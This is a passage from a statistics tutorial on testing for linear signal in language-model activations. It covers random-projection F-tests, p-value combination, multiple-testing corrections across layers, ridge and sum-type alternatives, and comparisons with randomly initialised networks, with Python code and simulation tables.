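| $j^{-1}$ | 0.13 | 55% |
| $j^{-1.5}$ | 0.32 | 43% |
| $j^{-2}$ | 0.47 | 35% |

Even with a steep spectrum, redrawing 20 times raises the false-positive rate sevenfold.

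### Averaging over projections

Fixing the seed in advance keeps the test's level at exactly 5%, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, and the power in the example stays at 66%.

Averaging $R^2$ over many projections does better. The average no longer follows a known distribution, so the researcher calibrates it by shuffling the labels while keeping all the matrices fixed. In the example, averaging over 10 projections raises the power from 66% to about 94%, and averaging over 50 raises it to about 96%. Two researchers who each average over 50 random projections reach different conclusions only about 2% of the time.

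Averaging $R^2$ over projections increases power by narrowing the null distribution. If the values from different projections have correlation $c$, the average of $B$ of them has $c + (1-c)/B$ times the variance of a single value. Once $B$ is several times $1/c$, more projections hardly help. For the $1/j$ spectrum, 50 projections are enough. With equal eigenvalues, about a thousand are needed, and they raise the power from 6% to only about 30%. In the limit of many projections, the average weights the sample's principal components smoothly, much as ridge regression does.

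Published projection tests have used very different numbers of projections. Lopes and colleagues used one, while Ouyang and colleagues combined 50. Ouyang and colleagues compared their approach with a single projection on breast-cancer data with 2,905 gene-expression features, using 1,000 random subsamples of patients with good and poor outcomes. Combining 50 projections raised the rejection rate from 21.6% to 55.0% with 20 and 15 patients in the two groups, and from 62.2% to 99.6% with 50 and 30.

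Liu, by contrast, found no benefit from ten projections. In one setting with 300 observations and 3,000 variables, power was 63.7% with one projection and 62.3% with ten. The simulation design probably explains this. About 60 directions held nearly all the variance and $k$ was 60, so the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.9 between redraws, which leaves little to average out. Liu's description of generating the projection ten times and "utilizing their mean" could also mean averaging the matrices themselves, which would just produce another normal random matrix.

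Srivastava and colleagues averaged p-values over 5,000 projections. They set the cut-off by simulating data with no signal, relying on a theorem that the null distribution of the average does not depend on the covariance matrix. For 40 tumour and 22 normal colon samples with 2,000 genes, the test rejected the null hypothesis if the average p-value was below 0.4259.

The theorem can't hold for steep spectra. If $k$ directions hold almost all the variance, every projection spans nearly the same subspace and gives nearly the same p-value. The average is then as variable as a single p-value and falls below 0.4259 in 43% of data sets with no signal. In the running example with a $1/j$ spectrum, a cut-off simulated with equal variances would give a false-positive rate of about a third. Shuffling the study's own labels avoids this problem. The colon result still holds, because its average p-value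 was 0.0045.

### Rules for combining dependent p-values

Some rules combine the p-values from $B$ projections without shuffling. One rule doubles their mean, which gives a valid p-value however the p-values depend on each other. To see why, let $g(p) = 2\max(0, 1-p/\alpha)$, which is nonnegative, convex and non-increasing, and averages $\alpha$ over a uniform p-value. If the mean p-value is at most $\alpha/2$, then the average of the $g(p_b)$ is at least $g(\alpha/2) = 1$ by convexity. That average has expectation $\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most $\alpha$.

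This protection reduces power. The rule rejects only if the mean p-value is below 0.025, although with weakly correlated redraws a mean slightly below 0.5 is already unusual. In the example, the rule's power is about 20%, much lower than that of a single projection.

The Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies the smallest p-value by $B$, is also valid under any dependence. It loses little power when the redraws are nearly independent, but a lot when they nearly coincide, because 50 redraws then provide about as much information as one, yet the p-value is still multiplied by 50.

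Ouyang and colleagues use the Cauchy combination,

$$T=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B\tan\{\pi(0.5-p_b)\},$$

and reject at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 6.31, the upper 5% point of the standard Cauchy distribution. Each term is a standard Cauchy variable under the null. An average of independent Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy, and so is an average of identical ones, so the rule is exact at both extremes. *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) uses the same rule, along with the harmonic mean of the p-values, because projections that are independent in the limit may still be correlated in a finite sample.

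Between the extremes, the Cauchy rule is approximate. Ouyang and colleagues prove that its tail probability becomes accurate as the significance level approaches zero, for normal data whose covariance eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds. At the 5% level they rely on simulation. With normal data and 2,000 variables, the false-positive rate was between 4.5% and 6.0%. It reached 8.7% with 200 observations of 200 variables, where subspaces of about 100 dimensions must overlap substantially. Activations with a steep spectrum also produce overlapping subspaces, so similar errors are likely.

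The table compares the methods for the running example with 50 projections. The first row uses only one.

| Method | What it assumes | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| One projection, seed fixed | a valid p-value | 66% |
| Average $R^2$, shuffled labels | exchangeable labels | over 90% |
| 50 times the smallest p-value | valid p-values | over 90% |
| Cauchy combination | redraws nearly independent or nearly identical | over 90% |
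| Twice the mean p-value | valid p-values | 20% |

For a yes/no label without nuisance variables, averaging with shuffled labels is the best choice because it is exact and loses no power. Simple shuffling fails when there are nuisance variables, but the researcher can instead apply a Bonferroni correction to the p-values from the adjusted F-test.

### Scanning layers and positions

Researchers usually test many layers, and sometimes several token positions at each. If 20 layers carry no signal and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is also 64%. Jalal-Kamali tested 20 of Llama's 80 layers and reported a p-value of about 0.005 for each of the 16 tested layers from layer 16 onward, without correcting for the number of layers.

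Bonferroni correction across 20 layers would require a p-value of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. No layer could have met this, however strong its signal, because the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is $1/201 \approx 0.00498$. That is low enough for 10 layers, where the threshold is 0.005, but not for 11. In general, $L$ tests need at least $20L-1$ shuffles, which is 399 for 20 layers, 1,599 for 80 layers, and 7,999 for 80 layers at five positions each.

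Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, ran ten such tests, for two kinds of label on five models' representations of 636 sentences. All ten p-values were 0.00498, so they only just pass a Bonferroni correction and can't be used to rank the results. One of the five representations was layer 24 of a Qwen model, which Zhao had picked in an earlier sweep because it matched the labels well. The shuffles did not repeat that sweep, so they don't account for the choice of layer. That choice must have had a negligible effect here, since the probe explained 78% of the variance in held-out scores, but it could matter for a weak signal.

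#### False-discovery control

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,i/L$, and rejects the null for the first $i$ tests. In Jalal-Kamali's scan, the threshold for the sixteenth p-value is 0.04, so all 16 layers pass easily. With 200 shuffles and 20 layers, if two layers have the smallest possible p-value, the procedure rejects the null for both.

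The procedure keeps the expected share of rejections that are false at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a suitable sense. Tests on neighbouring layers are probably positively dependent, since each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Dividing the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/20 \approx 3.6$ extends the guarantee to any form of dependence. The sixteenth threshold then becomes 0.011, and the same 16 layers pass.

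However, this error rate applies to the flagged layers as a group, so it doesn't support a claim about a particular layer, such as "the signal first appears at layer 16". The earliest flagged layer may well be a false rejection.

#### The permutation distribution of the maximum

The researcher can test individual layers with less loss of power than Bonferroni by applying each shuffle of the labels to all layers at once and recording the largest statistic across layers. A layer's adjusted p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as its own statistic, counting the real labels as one of the shuffles. If the researcher flags layers with adjusted p-values of at most 0.05, the probability of flagging any layer is at most 5% when the labels are unrelated to all of them. If some layers carry a signal, the probability of wrongly flagging any of the others is still at most 5%,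 provided the labels are independent of those other layers' activations taken together.

This method benefits from similarity between layers. If every two layers' statistics had a correlation of 0.8, a layer would need an unadjusted p-value of about 0.009, instead of 0.0025 under Bonferroni. By the normal approximation, the signal needed for 80% power would be about 30% larger than for a single layer, compared with nearly 50% larger under Bonferroni. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is $1/201$ for any number of layers, which is small enough to reject, although a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.015.

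The function below averages $R^2$ over 50 projections at each layer and returns the ordinary and adjusted p-values.

```
def scan_p(layers, y, k, draws=50, runs=1999, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    n = len(y)
    v = (y - y.mean()) / y.std()
    W = np.array([v] + [rng.permutation(v) for _ in range(runs)])
    T = []
    for X in layers:
        Xc = X - X.mean(axis=0)
        H = np.zeros((n, n))
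        for _ in range(draws):
            M = Xc @ rng.standard_normal((X.shape[1], k))
            Q = np.linalg.qr(M)[0]
            H += Q @ Q.T / draws
        t = np.sum((W @ H) * W, axis=1)
        T.append((t - t.mean()) / t.std())
    T = np.array(T)
    real = T[:, :1] - 1e-9
    return (T >= real).mean(axis=1), (T.max(axis=0) >= real).mean(axis=1)
```

Each entry of `layers` is a table with one row per prompt, in the same order as `y`. To also scan positions, the researcher adds one table for each combination of layer and position. A list with a single table gives the averaged test described earlier. The function standardises each layer's statistic because layers with steeper spectra have wider null distributions and would otherwise produce most of the maxima. If several prompts share a template, the shuffles must preserve those groups.

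#### p-values from the F-distribution

The F-distribution can give arbitrarily small p-values from a single regression. But a correction for many tests uses its far tail, where violations of the regression's assumptions distort p-values more. In the earlier example with 20 high-leverage prompts and 10% positive labels, the false-positive rate at the 5% level was 9%. At 0.0125%, the Bonferroni threshold for 400 tests, the same excess variance makes the rate more than ten times what it should be. F-based p-values are useful for a quick first look at a large scan, but the final claim should use p-values from shuffled labels where shuffling is valid.

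#### Avoiding the scan

A researcher who only wants to know whether *any* layer carries a signal can place the activations from all layers side by side and run one test. Twenty layers of 8,192 coordinates make 163,840 columns, which the projected test can handle. The researcher should first rescale each layer to the same total variance, or the layers with the largest activations will dominate the random projections. Running a single test avoids the need to correct for multiple testing, but a rejection doesn't identify which layer carries the signal. If earlier work already points to one layer and position, it is even simpler to test that one alone at the full 5% level, as long as the researcher commits to it in advance.

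## Choosing between this test and its rivals

When the label is yes/no and there is nothing to adjust for, shuffling the labels gives any test statistic the right false-positive rate. Power is then the main basis for choosing between the projected F-test and its rivals, and it depends on where the signal lies.

### The accuracy of a probe on held-out prompts

Probing studies that test for signal usually train a probe, measure its cross-validated accuracy and repeat the procedure on shuffled labels. Brain-imaging researchers do the same, and *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* compares this approach with tests of the difference between class means. The basic simulation has 40 observations of 23 uncorrelated variables, with class means $D = 1.2$ or 2.4 apart. At the smaller distance, versions of Hotelling's test with a regularised covariance matrix had clearly more power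 than tests based on the accuracy of a linear discriminant or a support vector machine. This advantage was smaller with heavy-tailed data but did not disappear. When the difference lay along a low-variance principal direction, neither approach was clearly better, and the unregularised versions of both did best.

The same paper analyses brain scans of about 200 people who each heard 20 voices and 20 other sounds. A test of means found 1,232 regions that distinguish the two kinds of sound. A test of classification accuracy found 441, and the test of means had also found 399 of these. Both tests used the same shuffles and error control.

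Accuracy loses power partly because it is coarse. With 40 observations it can take only 41 values, so a shuffled-label test often can't use its full 5% false-positive allowance, but breaking ties at random helped only a little. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far each observation falls from the decision boundary.

The loss is a constant factor. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied a linear discriminant that is trained on half the data and scored on the other half, for normal data with a known covariance matrix. For weak signals and balanced classes, their power formulas in the notation used here are

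$$\text{best test: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{ns}{\sqrt{2p}}-z_\alpha\right),\qquad \text{accuracy: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{ns}{\sqrt{2p}}-z_\alpha\right).$$

Both tests need a signal of order $\sqrt p/n$, so the accuracy test has the optimal rate, but it needs a signal $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$ times as strong. *Better-Than-Chance Classification* converts this into a sample about 6.3 times as large, assuming that $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. If $p$ is fixed, the sample must be about 2.5 times as large.

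Both figures are too pessimistic because the derivation mistakenly gives the held-out error rate a variance of $1/n$. That rate is an average of $n/2$ yes/no outcomes near 50%, so its variance is $1/(2n)$. The corrected factors are $\sqrt\pi \approx 1.8$ for the signal and $\pi \approx 3.1$ for the sample size.

Cross-validation does better than a single split, since it scores every prompt and trains on more of them. The same weak-signal approximation, extended to five folds, gives the extra signal that each score needs compared with the best test:

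| Score on held-out prompts | Extra signal needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, half the data held out | 77% |
| Accuracy, five folds | 27% |
| AUC, five folds | 13% |
| Average margin, five folds | 12% |

The margin is the probe's raw score, counted as positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Testing with AUC gives almost as much power as testing with the average margin because AUC uses the ranking of the scores, whereas accuracy uses only their signs. Held-out log loss is close to the average margin if the probe's predicted probabilities stay near 50%, but it loses part of its advantage over accuracy when the probe is overconfident, which is common when $p$ exceeds $n$. A study that already cross-validates a probe can therefore gain power by using AUC instead of accuracy as the statistic in a label-permutation test.

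These scores also measure readability. Their main cost is computing time, because the researcher has to retrain the probe for every shuffle.

### Sum-type and ridge tests

Sum-type tests add up the squared covariances between the label and every coordinate. Zhu and Bradic (2017), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in regression*, give the version by Goeman and colleagues as

$$\frac{y^\top XX^\top y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

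With centred data and a two-class label, this is proportional to the squared ordinary distance between the class means. It makes no attempt to invert the covariance matrix, so it exists for any $p$. Zhong and Chen, and later Cui, Guo and Zhong, built tests on the same quantity that leave out the terms pairing an observation with itself. Li and colleagues give the power of both as

$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\,\|\Sigma\beta\|^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}\right).$$

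A principal direction with variance $\lambda_j$ and weight $\tilde\beta_j$ contributes $\lambda_j^2\tilde\beta_j^2$ to $\|\Sigma\beta\|^2$, but $\lambda_j\tilde\beta_j^2$ to the explained variance. Sum-type tests therefore favour signals in high-variance directions more strongly than the projected test does.

The formula requires $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^4)$ to be negligible compared with $\mathrm{tr}^2(\Sigma^2)$, so a few directions must not dominate the variance. If the eigenvalues are proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, the condition fails whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2. With a $1/j$ spectrum, for example, the ratio stays near 0.4 however many coordinates there are. Li and colleagues warn that the test may then have the wrong false-positive rate even in large samples. The error is small at the 5% level. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, the statistic behaves like a chi-squared variable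 with one degree of freedom, and a normal cut-off gives a false-positive rate of about 7%. In simulations by Ouyang and colleagues with one dominant direction, two tests of this kind rejected a true null 6.1% to 8.9% of the time. The error is proportionally much larger at the stricter levels needed for a scan over layers, but setting the cut-off by shuffling the labels removes it at every level.

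*Ridge* tests lie between the two approaches. Let $d_i$ be the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ after centring, and $z_i$ the component of the label vector along the $i$-th eigenvector. The sum-type statistic is $\sum d_i z_i^2$, and the ridge statistic is

$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}\,z_i^2.$$

This statistic needs no random matrix, and if the penalty $\lambda$ makes the weights add up to $k$, it is nearly the same as the average $R^2$ over a very large number of random projections to $k$ dimensions.

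The table gives approximate power at the 5% level in the running example, with a $1/j$ spectrum and $s = 0.25$.

| Where the signal lies | One projection, $k=40$ | Ridge, weights adding up to 40 | Sum-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all directions | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| Directions 1–10 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Directions 51–150 | 14% | about 40% | 8% |
| Directions 1,001–4,096 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

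The ridge test has more power than a single projection in every row. The sum-type test does as well as the ridge test when the leading directions carry enough signal, but is close to useless otherwise.

The function below runs either test with shuffled labels.

```
from scipy.optimize import brentq

def ridge(k):
    def weight(d):
        lam = brentq(lambda l: np.sum(d / (d + l)) - k,
                     1e-8 * d.max(), d.sum())
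        return d / (d + lam)
    return weight

def quadratic_p(K, y, weight, runs=1999, seed=0):
    n = len(y)
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    C = np.eye(n) - 1 / n
    d, U = np.linalg.eigh(C @ K @ C)
    w = weight(np.clip(d, 0, None))
    v = y - y.mean()
    def stat(u):
        return np.sum(w * (U.T @ u) ** 2)
    real = stat(v) * (1 - 1e-12)
    hits = sum(stat(rng.permutation(v)) >= real for _ in range(runs))
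    return (1 + hits) / (runs + 1)
```

`quadratic_p(X @ X.T, y, ridge(40))` runs the ridge test, and replacing `ridge(40)` with `lambda d: d` runs the sum-type test. Computing $XX^\top$ takes about 655 million multiplications in the example, compared with 131 million for one projection to 80 dimensions, and each shuffle adds only about 160,000. Zhong and Chen's original statistic is far slower because, according to Li and colleagues, the number of operations grows like $n^4$, which is about 26 billion for 400 prompts.

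### What the efficiency bound says

Li and colleagues compare their test with the sum-type tests through the ratio of the signal terms in the two power formulas, which they call relative efficiency. A value below 1 favours the projected test. Under Assumption A, which spreads the signal evenly over the whitened directions, they prove that with high probability the ratio is at most

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad \rho=\frac kn.$$

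The bound tends to zero if the trace ratio grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Li and colleagues print $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt n$, but that condition cannot be met because the trace ratio is always at least 1.

For eigenvalues proportional to $j^{-1/2}$, they conclude that the projected test does better as $n$ and $p$ grow, but the bound doesn't show this at realistic sizes. With 400 prompts, 4,096 coordinates and $k = n/2$, the bound is about 17, or 18 by their simplified formula for this spectrum. An upper bound above 1 doesn't establish which test is better.

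A direct calculation is more informative. The squared trace ratio is the participation ratio, here about 1,800, and the factor of 4 in the bound is slack from the proof. Without it, the ratio at $k = n/2$ is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\text{participation ratio}}{n}}\approx 4.2,$$

so the sum-type test is better. Its power for $s = 0.25$ is about 15%, compared with 7% for the projected test. Under Assumption A, the projected test comes out ahead only if the participation ratio is below $n/4$, or 100 in this example. The $1/j$ spectrum meets that condition, but both tests then have less than 8% power.

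### The published simulations

Li and colleagues also ran the two sum-type tests in their simulations with 50 observations of 500 variables. The slow-decay settings used eigenvalues proportional to $1/\log^2(i+1)$ and $k = 25$. The fast-decay settings used $k = 12$, with the heavy-tailed regressors and $i^{-2/3}$ spectrum mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of runs in which each test missed the signal when $\beta$ had length 1.

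| Decay | Size of $\Sigma$ (Frobenius norm) | Projected F-test | Cui, Guo and Zhong | Zhong and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| Slow | 100 | 1.4% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Slow | 300 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Fast | 50 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Fast | 100 | 1.4% | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| Fast | 300 | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.4% |

The projected test does worse than a rival only in the first row, where the test of Cui, Guo and Zhong has fewer misses. With $\beta$ five times as long, the projected test had the fewest misses in all six settings. Liu and colleagues also report that their version outperformed existing tests in the models they considered, and they give a sufficient condition for it to be more efficient.

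Guo and Toulis repeated the slow-decay design as Li and colleagues describe it, but obtained very different results. For a Frobenius norm of 100 and $\beta$ of length 1, the projected test had 12.4% power and the test of Cui, Guo and Zhong had 41.9%. Li and colleagues' table implies 98.6% for the projected test.

The theory supports the lower figure. With this spectrum, 25 random mixtures keep about 15% of the signal and turn the rest into noise, which gives a power of about 13%. Even with no noise in the outcome, the power would be only about 20%. The test therefore cannot reach Li and colleagues' figures of 98% to 100% on the design they describe, and the code behind their table probably did something else. Until someone explains the difference, the slow-decay rows are not evidence for the test.

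#### The invariance-based test

Guo and Toulis's test uses the squared length of the ridge regression's fitted values, $\sum_i \{d_i/(d_i+\lambda)\}^2 z_i^2$, and finds its null distribution by randomly flipping the signs of the outcomes. For labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, this relabels every prompt by a coin toss. Shuffling the labels instead keeps the class sizes fixed and is usually the more natural choice for a probing study.

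In the slow-decay setting above, their test had 49.1% power. With normal data and eigenvalues proportional to $1/i$, it had 60.9%, compared with 55.9% for Cui, Guo and Zhong's test and 26.0% for the projected test.

The value $\lambda = \log(p/n) \approx 2.3$ is tiny next to the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which average above 900 in the slow-decay setting, so the fitted values nearly reproduce the outcomes. The test can then distinguish one set of signs from another only by the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the outcomes exactly. A real signal makes that vector shorter, so the test can work even though the regression fits nearly perfectly whatever the signs.

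The proof that the test reaches the minimax rate assumes independent normal regressors and requires $p$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/2-\delta}$ for some $\delta > 0$. With 400 prompts, $\sqrt n$ is 20, so the proof doesn't support that claim for activations with 4,096 coordinates. The test's level doesn't depend on this limit on $p$. The power results for $p > n$ come from simulation.

#### Two results that don't carry over to probing

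The projected test did beat Guo and Toulis's test when the regressors had extremely heavy tails and the noise was normal, detecting the signal in at least 99.8% of runs compared with 54% to 90%. This is probably because an observation with enormous regressors also has an enormous outcome and a leverage close to 1, which inflates $F$. The same effect may have helped the projected test in Li and colleagues' fast-decay simulations. It doesn't help in a probing study with yes/no labels, because those labels can't be enormous.

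In another set of simulations, only the first five coordinates had nonzero weights. With 80 observations of 550 variables, the strongest signal and normal noise, the projected test had 74% to 79% power, the test of Cui, Guo and Zhong had 12% to 33%, and Guo and Toulis's test had 92% to 97%. However, the projected test as published has no intercept, and the regressors had means between 2 and 3. Under that signal the average outcome is about 1.4, more than five standard errors from zero, so the projected test could reject the null without using any variation in the regressors. Guo and Toulis's statistic has no intercept either, which may explain part of its power. If both tests included an intercept, the ranking could be quite different.

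#### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper pointed out that the test's power drops sharply if the noise standard deviation in the simulations rises to 10, which matters for probing.

High noise limits the power of every test. In the slow-decay setting with a Frobenius norm of 100 and $\beta$ of length 1, the original noise standard deviation of 1 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $s \approx 1.9$, so the regressors explain about 65% of the outcome's variance. Raising the standard deviation to 10 divides $s$ by 100, and the regressors then explain about 2%. With 50 observations at that noise level, even a t-test along the signal's exact direction would have only about 16% power. More prompts or a less noisy label would increase the power.

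The same reviewer complained that the simulations varied too few factors and asked where the test performs poorly. Another doubted that real spectra would behave as well as simulated ones, and the meta-reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper called the experiments "rather limiting". Guo and Toulis's simulations address part of this, and their results are mostly unfavourable to the test, which does poorly when the spectrum is nearly flat or the signal lies in low-variance directions. The best way to address the doubt about real spectra is to plant signals in the study's own activations, and the same check works for both `quadratic_p` and the projected test.

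### A few strong coordinates

If only one coordinate out of 4,096 carries the signal, a test that sums over all of them loses it in the noise from the others. Maximum-type tests avoid this by using only the strongest coordinate. Zhu and Bradic's statistic, for example, is $\sqrt n$ times the largest correlation between the label and any coordinate.

If the 4,096 coordinates are independent and carry no signal, their largest absolute correlation with the label across 400 prompts exceeds about 0.22 in only 5% of data sets. For a test based on this largest correlation to have 80% power, a coordinate needs a correlation of about 0.26 with the label, and so explains 7% of the label's variance. In a balanced data set, that coordinate alone would separate the classes with an AUC of about 0.65. Correlation doesn't depend on the coordinate's variance, so the test can find a signal in a low-variance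 coordinate that random projection would almost entirely discard.

Zhu and Bradic prove that their test is minimax optimal when at least one coordinate covaries strongly enough with the label, even if all the weights are nonzero. The theorem requires the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ to stay between fixed bounds and $\log p$ to be small compared with $n^{1/8}$. In the running example, $\log p$ is 8.3 and $n^{1/8}$ is 2.1, so we can't rely on the theorem there.

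Theoretical cut-offs for maximum-type tests can also be badly wrong in small samples, a problem avoided by computing the cut-off from shuffled labels. Ouyang and colleagues simulated a well-known test of this type by Cai and colleagues with 2,000 variables and 25 observations. It rejected a true null 27% or 47% of the time, depending on the covariance matrix. With the matrix that gave 27%, the rate fell to 4% at 200 observations.

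Ouyang and colleagues also add a maximum-type term to their combination of 50 projections, which increases the Cauchy statistic by about $\sqrt n$ if any standardised difference between the class means exceeds a high threshold. The term is supposed to be zero under the null, but with 25 observations of 2,000 variables it was zero in as few as 5% of null data sets, and the false-positive rate was about 18%. With 200 observations, the extra false positives almost disappeared.

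*Adaptive Test Procedure for High Dimensional Regression Coefficient* covers the range between the two extremes. It ranks the squared correlations and computes a series of sums, from the largest value alone up to the largest half, then merges their p-values with the Cauchy combination. In its simulations with 100 observations of 200 variables, the maximum-type test performed best when very few weights were nonzero, and sum-type tests did much better once the signal was moderately spread out. The combined test was usually close to the best for moderate and large numbers of nonzero weights. Its false-positive rate ranged from 4.4% to 6.9% across all settings.

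The supporting theory assumes normal regressors, bounded eigenvalues and correlations that decay towards zero as coordinates get further apart in the ordering, but activation coordinates have no meaningful order and their spectra are usually steep. A safer way to get the same flexibility is to compute a ridge statistic and a maximum-type statistic for each shuffle of the labels, standardise both and take the larger, as in a scan over layers.

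Sparse tests suit activations only when individual coordinates are meaningful, because rotating the coordinate system can spread a signal from one coordinate over thousands. The ridge test is the better default unless there is reason to expect a few strong coordinates.

### Signals that are not linear

All these tests miss a label that leaves the class averages equal, apart from accidental rejections when the classes differ in spread. Kernel tests can detect such labels. They replace the inner products in $XX^\top$ with another measure of similarity, such as

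$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. `quadratic_p` accepts this matrix in place of `X @ X.T`. *Better-Than-Chance Classification* makes the related point that a non-linear classifier is no more flexible than a test of means, because the test can work in the same transformed space.

*Nonparametric Testing Under Randomized Sketching* (2022) combines kernels with random projection to reduce computation on large data sets. It derives the smallest number of projections sufficient for the minimax rate in kernel ridge regression and adds an adaptive version for when the smoothness of the relationship is unknown. With a few hundred prompts, the full kernel matrix is small, so projection reduces computation only a little.

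High dimension can make kernel tests less sensitive to non-linear structure. For normal activations with a $1/j$ spectrum, squared distances between prompts vary by only about 20% around their average. If $h^2$ is close to that average, the exponential is nearly a straight line over this range, and the kernel test behaves much like the linear sum-type test. A researcher looking for non-linear structure should therefore first reduce the activations to a few principal components. A kernel test can also reject because of non-linear structure alone, so a rejection should not count as evidence that a linear probe could work.

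### Matching the test to the situation

The projected F-test has an advantage when shuffling is invalid, as with numerical nuisance variables, or awkward, as in a first scan of many layers. In most other situations, one of its rivals is the better choice.

| Situation | Test |
|---|---|
| Yes/no label, no nuisance variables, location of the signal unknown | Ridge statistic, shuffled labels |
| Signal probably in the leading principal directions | Sum-type statistic or F-test on principal components |
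| Numerical nuisance variables, such as prompt length | Projected F-test with the nuisance variables in both regressions |
| Quick first look at hundreds of layers and positions | Projected F-test |
| A few individually meaningful coordinates | Maximum-type statistic, shuffled labels |
| Unclear whether the signal is sparse or spread out | Larger of the standardised ridge and maximum-type statistics, shuffled labels |
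| Classes that may differ only in spread or shape | Kernel statistic on a few principal components, shuffled labels |
| Readability matters as well as presence | Cross-validated AUC, shuffled labels |
| Far fewer coordinates than prompts | Classical F-test |

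## What a rejection or a non-rejection entitles one to say

Suppose the test on 400 prompts rejects the global null, with $F = 1.47$ and a p-value of 0.010. The researcher may say that some linear combination of the activation coordinates predicts the label in the population the prompts came from, at the layer and token position tested. The rejection does not establish that the model learned the concept or acts on it, because the association could also exist in an untrained network, reflect something that merely accompanies the concept, or play no part in the model's output.

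### Comparing with untrained networks

Even an untrained network's activations can predict a label that depends on which words a prompt contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how much of a probe's success this explains. In three experiments, it compares a probe fitted to a trained model's activations with the same probe fitted to those of 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using ten-fold cross-validation.

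| Label | Model and data | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, activations averaged over each of 1,000 film-review sentences | far better at every layer | no layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT, individual tokens in 500 sentences | better | only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m, activations averaged over the name | far better | clearly better in the final layers |

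In the place experiment, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. At the last layer, their lead over the random copies was about 25 times the copies' standard deviation, so training these layers certainly contributed, although most of the predictable variation was already in the embeddings.

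The sentiment result rules out treating better-than-chance accuracy as evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, and the test was fairly insensitive. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers.

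Other studies have found the same problem with labels that look more abstract. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on an untrained checkpoint scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that involve comparing numbers, probably because the training and test sets shared individual numbers, which let a probe learn a value for each number from its token. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that the intermediate quantities of an algorithm were sometimes nearly as easy to decode before training as after.

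The projected F-test fits into this comparison as follows:

1. Record the trained model's activations on the study's prompts, and the activations of $B$ random copies on the same prompts.
2. For each network, regress the real labels on $k$ random mixtures and average $R^2$ over, say, 50 projections, so that a lucky draw matters less.
3. Count the random copies whose average is at least as high as the trained model's, add one, and divide by $B+1$.

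Comparing the trained model with copies that have random weights changes the null hypothesis from $\beta = 0$ to the hypothesis that the trained model's $R^2$ is just another draw from the distribution that random weights produce on these prompts and labels. This new null can be true even when $\beta$ is far from zero. The p-value is calculated from the copies' $R^2$ values instead of the F-distribution, because the copies can all have large F-statistics. If 23 of 100 copies match or beat the trained model, the p-value is 24/101, or 0.24, even though the ordinary test gave 0.010. Both results can be correct. The label is associated with the activations, but there is no evidence that training strengthened the association.

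The randomness behind this p-value comes from the weights, so the p-value doesn't account for which prompts were sampled. The ordinary test's p-value does, which is a reason to report both.

A rejection here can also come from a change in the covariance spectrum. For example, an ideal linear probe might do equally well on the trained model and the random copies, with $s = 0.25$, while 40 mixtures keep 28% of the signal in the trained model and 8% in the copies. With 400 prompts, the average F-statistics would then be about 1.6 and 1.2. In that case, training has moved the signal into directions with more variance without adding linear information. Comparing held-out AUC as well helps to distinguish this from a real gain in linear information.

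*Dead Salmons* also suggests a comparison with randomly rotated activations, which takes less computation but is useless with this test. If $Q$ is a rotation, $QS$ has the same distribution as $S$, so the F-statistics from $XQS$ and $XS$ have the same distribution.

### Control labels and correlates

Control labels are artificial labels that share some feature of the real ones but have nothing to do with the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits the idea to Hewitt and Liang, who proposed reporting a probe's *selectivity*, its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. This was partly meant to catch probes flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels. The F-test's degrees of freedom already account for that flexibility, so giving every prompt a fresh random label only checks that the test rejects 5% of the time. Control labels are more informative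 when they follow a suspected correlate.

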